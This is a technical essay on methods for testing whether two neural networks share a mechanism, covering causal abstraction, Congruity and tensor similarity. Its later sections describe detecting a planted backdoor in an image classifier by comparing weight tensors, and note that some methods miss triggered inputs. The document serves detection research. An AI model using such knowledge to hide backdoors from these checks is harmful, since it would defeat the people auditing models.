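In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a serious objection to causal abstraction. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments with randomly initialised language models, the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on a task of completing sentences about Mary and John, even though the models couldn't do the task.

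If the layer's activations still distinguish all the inputs, the map can recover the input and do the computation itself, like the arbitrary maps in the first section. After each swap, it only has to output an activation that produces the required result. Q's hidden units hold x and y + z, which don't distinguish all the inputs, so no map can recover the subtotal x + y from them.

The same objection applies to comparisons of two networks, since the second network can take the place of the algorithm. One could restrict the map to avoid this, but the restriction needs a justification. Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy without an assumption about how networks encode information.

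Most researchers use linear maps because they hypothesize that networks encode features as directions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worry that this is too restrictive. They prefer to allow any invertible map in principle and to treat each proposed way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. Some evidence supports their caution. A few known features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, and recurrent networks can share their dynamics even when no linear map relates their states.

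A better reason to use linear maps is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can directly use anything a linear map can extract. A map with several nonlinear steps may compute something that the network computes only in later layers, or not at all.

For two networks of the same design, a stricter option is to allow only maps built from the symmetries described earlier, such as reordering units. These maps can't add any computation, and the restriction doesn't depend on any theory of features. It may be too narrow, though, since it excludes the map from A to C.

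One can test whether a class of maps is too powerful by fitting maps from it to a network with random weights, the same control used for stitching. If the maps still fit well, the class is too powerful. Sutter and colleagues deliberately chose maps flexible enough to fail this test.

### Many explanations for one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Suppose a network copies x, y and z into three hidden units and then adds them. Rotating the first two coordinates gives (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. If we replace only the first of these with its value from the source, the output is always the source's x + y plus the base's z, so the hypothesis that the network adds x and y first has an IIA of 100%. The hypothesis that it adds y and z first also has an IIA of 100% after a different rotation, even though the network adds all three numbers in a single step.

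Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this problem is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They removed parts of the network in every possible way and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read each remaining unit as a logic gate. There were 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.
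- **Algorithm first.** They took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, after discarding any that a larger mapping included. Both formulas had at least one.

The numbers grew rapidly with the size of the network, as these medians over many networks show:

| Units per hidden layer | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first explanations |
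|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Among networks for which the search found an explanation, fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

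These networks are tiny, and a task with two binary inputs does little to constrain an explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because many were about equally simple. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole state of the network, including the parts it leaves out, and combining several kinds of evidence. Another option is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it.

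When two networks each have thousands of valid explanations, a shared algorithm is easy to find. Some of the explanations may well coincide, and a researcher who looks only for a favoured one will find it in both. A direct map between the networks is more constrained, because it must send each activation in one network to the other's activation on the same input. For A and C, three inputs determine the affine map completely. In larger networks, the map is also unique if the activations vary in every direction, but which part of the state to call shared can still be ambiguous.

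### States that no input produces

Like a stitch, a swap can succeed by pushing a network into a state it never reaches on its own. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that interventions can activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent the mechanism.

A small network shows how this can happen. Its input is 1 or −1, it has three hidden units, and its output should equal its input:

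- The first unit holds the input, but the output layer ignores it.
- The second unit is always 0, although the output layer would count it double.
- The third unit holds the input, and the output layer reads it.

The network therefore relies entirely on its third unit. Suppose we leave that unit unchanged and swap the component of the first two units along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of −1, the first two units change from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, as if the swap had replaced the network's representation of the input. The opposite swap also works, so the IIA is 100% for a direction the network does not normally use.

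In reply to Makelov and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that explanations found with such interventions still predict and control the network's behaviour. That may be enough for steering one model, but it isn't enough to show that two networks work in the same way, because a map could match a pathway that one network uses with a dormant pathway in the other.

A swap can be a sensible test even if it creates a state that no input produces. The earlier swap that gave A the activations (4, 3) is an example, because each unit has a value that it takes on ordinary inputs and only the combination is new. In the network with the dormant pathway, however, the swap gives the second unit a value that it never otherwise takes. It therefore helps to check whether the swapped parts stay within their normal ranges, and whether the swap still works when the supposedly dormant units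 are held at their usual values.

### Finding the inputs on which a match fails

An IIA of 75% could mean that an alignment fails at random or that it works perfectly on three quarters of the sources. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network handles correctly.
2. Swap activations between every two inputs, in both directions. Link the two if both swaps give the predicted outputs.
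3. Look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small was fine-tuned to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are simple comparisons between tokens. One place in the network tracked only r, although it seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. In the main group of linked inputs, "p and q" was almost always false, so the final answer equaled r. Repeating the procedure uncovered "p and q" as a separate step, and then p as a part of it. This also ruled out the logically equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)" as the network's method.

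The method was also informative on two language models. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position. Only 24% of the pairs had a link. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last, but not for those in between. A classifier used SAE features to predict the group, and swaps within the predicted group had an IIA of 98%.

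In Llama-3.1-8B, a subspace that supposedly held the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3%. It worked within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones, but not for languages in general.

Applying the same procedure to A and C, with the whole numbers from −20 to 20 as inputs, would link all 31 inputs from −10 upwards and leave the other ten unlinked. This result is more useful than a score because it shows where to look for the cause.

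However, any hypothesis can look good on a small enough group, so the size of the group matters as much as the IIA within it. As the logic task shows, even a large group can fit the wrong variable. Li, Tan and colleagues mostly tested single-variable hypotheses and had to specify the task in advance. The method also can't find failures on kinds of input that nobody included, such as pictures that trigger a backdoor.

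### Criteria for a correspondence

*Causal Abstraction* gives the basic condition for an accurate correspondence, and the objections to it show what else a claim about two networks should report. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. A correspondence also needs checks like these, because two networks could share a minor component while unmatched parts produce most of their behaviour.

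None of the criteria has an agreed pass mark. The last column shows how A and C fare:

| Criterion | What to check | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted map | The map comes from a class chosen in advance, for a stated reason | An affine map is enough, but reordering and rescaling units is not |
| Both directions | Swaps work from each network into the other, and within each | Swaps from A into C always work; swaps from C into A fail for sources below −10 |
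| Causal effect | Matching changes to the two networks have matching effects on their outputs | Holds for every change to the hidden layer |
| Coverage of inputs | The tests include unusual inputs, and the claim names those on which the match fails | Holds for x ≥ −10 and fails for every lower x |
| Share of behaviour explained | The matched parts account for the outputs, and the unmatched parts contribute little | The map covers both hidden units, so nothing is left over |
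| Controls | The same procedure fails on random or unrelated networks, and swapped parts stay within their normal ranges | No affine map produces C's activations from the units ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) |

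## Can a shared mechanism be tested without describing it first?

Most of the tests in the previous section require someone to propose an algorithm or a map first, which is often the hardest part for a large model. Two recent methods try to avoid this step. Congruity, which Sun and Toneva presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, compares families of slightly altered networks. Tensor similarity, from Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, compares two networks' weights without running either network, but it works only for a special kind of network.

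### Comparing families of networks

Sun and Toneva treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In principle, one can apply this definition without writing down either explanation. Because the definition compares sets of networks, one also doesn't have to choose among the thousands of explanations that may fit a single network.

Nobody can list every network that implements an explanation, so Congruity takes a sample. It alters parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and assumes that the altered network, or variant, still works in the same way. If two models share a mechanism, as Sun and Toneva put it in their conference slides, suitable alterations should make one look like the other. The procedure is:

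1. Make two variants of the first network, h₁ and h₁*, and two of the second, h₂ and h₂*.
2. Add 1 to a running total, s, if h₁ is at least as close to h₁* as it is to h₂.
3. Add 1 to s if h₂ is at least as close to h₂* as it is to h₁.
4. Repeat these steps n times and compute the score, 1 − |s/n − 1|.

To measure how close two variants are, one joins the activations of all the layers in each variant into a single list, then uses a linear map to predict each list from the other. The distance is the larger of the two errors. (The formal definition also rules out maps that lengthen any vector.)

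In the adding networks from the previous section, P's hidden units hold x + y and z, while Q's hold x and y + z. Suppose each network also has a third unit that doesn't affect the output and computes a different random function of the input in each variant. Two variants of P then differ only in the third unit. A variant of Q also differs from them in the first two units, because no linear map can recover x from x + y and z. Each network's variants are therefore closer to each other than to the variants of the other network. With n = 100, s is about 200 and the score is about 0.

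If we replace Q with a copy of P whose units are reordered, a linear map can undo the reordering. Each comparison is then like a coin toss. The first network might contribute 48 to the total and the second 51, for a score of 0.99.

The score can be misleading because it depends only on the total. If the first network contributed a count of 100 and the second a count of 0, the score would be a perfect 1, even though the variants were easy to tell apart. This could happen if one network's variants differed much more among themselves than the other's. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal the problem.

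### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be converted into transformers. Four sort the list first. One of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate, and another checks whether neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount. The other two look for duplicates without sorting.

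For each algorithm, they trained 100 transformers to respond to interchange interventions as the converted program does. The transformers had two to six layers and activation vectors with 32 to 2,048 entries, and all were at least 96% accurate. Networks that shared an algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one. The score therefore seems to reflect partial similarity, since the sorting algorithms share their first step.

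This is good evidence that Congruity can work despite differences in size. But the variants came from training new networks to follow a known algorithm, which isn't possible when the algorithm is unknown. The experiment doesn't test the more practical method of altering unused parts of an existing network.

### Names and parts of speech

Sun and Toneva used that method on GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was again to complete the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in the Pythia models. To make a variant, Sun and Toneva replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those from a sentence in which the two names were swapped. They made ten variants of each model and compared them on 200 sentences.

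The average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two families. This matches the circuit studies, and Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could have interpreted Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B for this task. But two pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name-copying heads might be the reason, but they aren't sure.

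The two families also differ in their training data, tokenisers and design details, any of which could make their representations differ. Separating these causes from the mechanism would require comparing two models from different families that use the same mechanism, or two from the same family that use different mechanisms.

The third experiment compared how GPT-2 names a word's part of speech after seeing a few examples with how it predicts the next token of ordinary text. Sun and Toneva expected the two processes to be most alike when the next token depended mainly on grammar. As a baseline, they compared the part-of-speech task with the prediction of all kinds of token, which gave a score of 0.48.

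Closing brackets and quotation marks scored significantly higher than the baseline, as did sentence-ending punctuation. Articles and prepositions did not score significantly higher, which Sun and Toneva had expected because the right preposition often depends on meaning. For instance, "at", "into" and "for" are all grammatical after "The students are looking". Opening brackets and punctuation in general scored only slightly above the baseline.

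These differences are suggestive, but the baseline makes individual scores hard to interpret. The baseline is higher than the 0.43 average between different sorting algorithms, even though it includes many tokens that should have little to do with parts of speech. A score of about 0.5 doesn't mean that two processes are half the same, and scores from different experiments may not be comparable.

### What one still has to know

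Testing congruity doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but it requires knowing which parts of the network can change without affecting the algorithm. In the language models, this knowledge came from finding the circuits first. Sun and Toneva reply that a complete or minimal circuit isn't necessary, because it's enough to find components that are individually unimportant, which existing methods can do efficiently.

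Components that don't matter individually may still matter together. If two heads both copy "Mary" to the output, removing either may change nothing, but removing both could make the model fail. One should therefore check that every variant still does the task. Even if a variant does, it may do so in a different way, because the alteration may have activated a backup mechanism.

The choice of alterations also determines the level of detail. The four sorting algorithms count as different if variants may change only parts that an algorithm doesn't use, but as the same if variants may also replace the check that follows the sorting with another that gives the same answer. Sun and Toneva prove that one has to choose a level of detail, since otherwise any two networks with equal outputs would count as equivalent. In part of the proof, they build a third network that runs both originals side by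 side and averages their outputs. Each original is then a valid simplified description of this third network.

Another limitation is that congruity uses a linear distance, so it could give a low score to networks like the recurrent ones described earlier, whose states may match only through a nonlinear map. Sun and Toneva point out that transforming the activations before comparing them would allow for more complicated geometry. But someone would have to choose and justify the transformation, as with the maps used in causal abstraction.

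### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva define a distance between two explanations using the networks that implement them, and prove an upper and a lower bound on it. For each network that implements one explanation, they find the nearest network that implements the other. The distance between the explanations is the largest of these gaps, taken in both directions.

According to the upper bound, two explanations are close if the networks being compared have similar representations and similar outputs, certain error terms are small, and the implementations of each explanation don't vary much. The last condition is hard to meet because an explanation that leaves many details open can be implemented in very different ways. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that their larger permutation networks probably contained many parts that their algorithms didn't need. In such cases the bound may be too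 loose to be useful.

The lower bound is meant to show that very different representations imply different explanations. It takes the distance between the representations, subtracts two error terms and the disagreement between the outputs, then divides by a number that depends on how sensitive the representations are to changes in the circuit. But a lemma in the same paper proves, under the same assumptions, that the distance can't exceed the sum of the subtracted terms, so the bound is never positive and can't show that two explanations differ. For example, if the error terms are 0.1 each and the outputs differ by 0.05, the bound is positive only when the representations are more than 0.25 apart, but by the lemma they are at most 0.25 apart.

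The theory defines a representation so that linear maps can predict the output from every layer, and every layer from the output, up to error terms. Under this definition, networks with similar outputs automatically have similar representations. Real hidden layers often hold information that the output lacks, so their error terms may be large. The case for using Congruity to detect different mechanisms therefore rests on the experiments.

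### Comparing weights directly

Tensor similarity avoids both the search for a circuit and the choice of test inputs. It does so by restricting the design of the networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues study networks that multiply weighted sums together instead of applying a function such as ReLU to each one. A bilinear layer computes

output = D[(Lx) ⊙ (Rx)],

where L and R are the weights for two sets of sums, ⊙ multiplies the sums pair by pair, and D combines the products into outputs. The input x includes an extra entry that is always 1, which lets the layer use constants and single inputs as well as products. Attention can also work this way if one multiplies two linear attention patterns and leaves out the usual softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions.

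Each output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products of two inputs. Their coefficients form a tensor, which is a table that can have more than two dimensions:

Tₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Dₖₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ.

Here k numbers the outputs, i and j number the inputs, and h numbers the hidden units. The tensor fully determines the layer's function. Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two tensors, S and T:

sim(S, T) = ⟨S, T⟩ / (‖S‖ ‖T‖).

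In the simplest version, ⟨S, T⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖S‖ is √⟨S, S⟩. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a version that weights the entries so that ⟨S, T⟩ equals the average product of the networks' outputs over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. One can calculate this average exactly from the networks' weights, without sampling inputs.

### An example with two inputs

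Three small networks show how the calculation works. For simplicity, they leave out the constant input:

| Network | How it works | Output |
|---|---|---|
| F | Multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂ | x₁² − x₂² |
| G | Squares each input, subtracts the second square from the first, and doubles the result | 2x₁² − 2x₂² |
| H | Does the same as F, then adds x₁x₂ | x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂ |

To compare them:

1. Write F's coefficients as a table. Its rows are (1, −1) and (1, −1), so the coefficient of x₁x₂ is −1 and the coefficient of x₂x₁ is 1.
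2. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal, only the sum of their coefficients matters. Replace both with their average, which is 0. The rows become (1, 0) and (0, −1).
3. G's rows are (2, 0) and (0, −2). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 2 + 2 = 4. The tables' lengths are √2 and √8, and their product is also 4, so the similarity is 1.
4. H's averaged rows are (1, ½) and (½, −1). Its similarity to F is 2/(√2 × √2.5), or about 0.89.

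Without the averaging in step 2, F and G would have a similarity of 0.71. The version based on normally distributed inputs also gives F and G a similarity of 1, and it gives F and H a similarity of 0.89. F and H agree whenever either input is zero, so a test that varied one input at a time, with the other held at zero, would find no difference between them.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the similarity is 1 if and only if one network's outputs equal the other's multiplied by the same positive constant on every possible input. This holds because each function of this kind has exactly one averaged tensor, and the cosine between two tensors is 1 only if one is a positive multiple of the other. The similarity ignores the constant, which is usually harmless but can matter for a classifier, because doubling all its output scores makes it more confident.

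The guarantee is weaker for networks with several layers, whose full tensors are too large to write down. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculate the networks' similarity one layer at a time and average the coefficients only within each layer. For example, one network might compute x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiply them in the second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂², but their first layers have no coefficients in common, so this method gives a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still guarantees that the functions are proportional, but a low score doesn't prove that they differ.

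### What a perfect score leaves open

A tensor similarity of 1 means that two networks compute proportional functions, but it doesn't show that they do so by the same steps. F multiplies a sum by a difference, whereas G squares the inputs separately, yet their similarity is 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore claim too much when they describe tensor similarity as a way to verify that two networks have identical internal logic.

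One could compare the steps by applying the measure to matching layers. But the coordinates that connect two layers can also be arbitrary, so one would first have to match them, which again requires finding a map.

The measure also does not apply to most current networks, including A, B and C from the first section, because ReLU and softmax are not built from multiplication and addition alone. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that networks using only these two operations can perform about as well as standard ones. If so, developers could choose designs that are easier to compare. Researchers could also train a multiplicative replacement for an existing model, but they would then have to show that it works like the original.

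### Tensor similarity in trained networks

Most of the experiments compare checkpoints from a single training run, so they mainly test whether the measure can detect a change. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer on addition modulo 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly learned the training pairs, and its accuracy on the rest later jumped from chance to perfect. Tensor similarity distinguished between the network at the start of training, after it had memorised the training pairs, and at the end. It also showed that the network kept changing after it could answer every held-out pair correctly. The frequencies the network used settled only near the end of training.

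The house-number classifier with a backdoor was a harder test. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. To measure how clearly each method detected the change, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculated the average similarity between checkpoints from the same side of it, then subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from before and after:

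| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| Parts of the tensors that produce the score for 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only for someone who already knew the trigger. The tensors gave a weaker signal without that knowledge, and comparing them one digit at a time could help locate the change. But this experiment had checkpoints from before the attack to compare with. A separately trained network might differ for many harmless reasons, which would make a backdoor harder to recognise.

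In one experiment with two seeds, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculated the difference between a classifier's tensors before and after it learned to recognise 9s. They compared this difference with the tensors of a second classifier, trained from another seed, as it learned, forgot and relearned the digit. The similarity rose when the second classifier learned or relearned 9s and fell when it forgot them, most clearly in the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9. This is encouraging evidence that the two networks learned 9s in similar ways, but both were small, with only one bilinear layer.

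The largest network Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested was a two-layer language model with attention but no MLP layers and about 2.9 million parameters. They compared 101 checkpoints from its training. The other measures mostly separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several later periods separated by sharp transitions. The experiment doesn't establish what the model learned at each transition. Some of the changes may concern inputs unlike any real text, since tensor similarity covers every possible input.

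A smaller experiment shows when this can matter. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine kinds of input. For eight of them, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with output similarity. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, and the correlation fell to 0.61. The networks had learned never to choose that number, so many of their weights had no effect on the answer but still affected the tensors.

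### What each test can certify

The two methods need different information, and their scores support different conclusions:

| | Congruity | Tensor similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Networks it can compare | Any with recordable activations and suitable variants | Only those built from multiplication and addition |
| What one must supply | Inputs for the task, and parts that can change without affecting the mechanism | Both networks' weights |
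| Inputs it covers | Those in the sample | All possible inputs |
| What a perfect score supports | Evidence of a shared mechanism, if the variants are suitable and the two counts agree | Proof that the functions are proportional |
| Other reasons for a low score | A nonlinear relation between the activations, or unrelated differences between the models | Differences on inputs that never occur or, in deep networks, different routes to one function |

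Congruity could distinguish F from G even though their tensor similarity is 1. F's hidden unit holds x₁² − x₂², and no linear map can recover from that the two separate squares in G's hidden units. But congruity could also be high between a clean classifier and one with a backdoor if none of the test images contained the trigger. Tensor similarity would reflect the difference if both classifiers had the right design.
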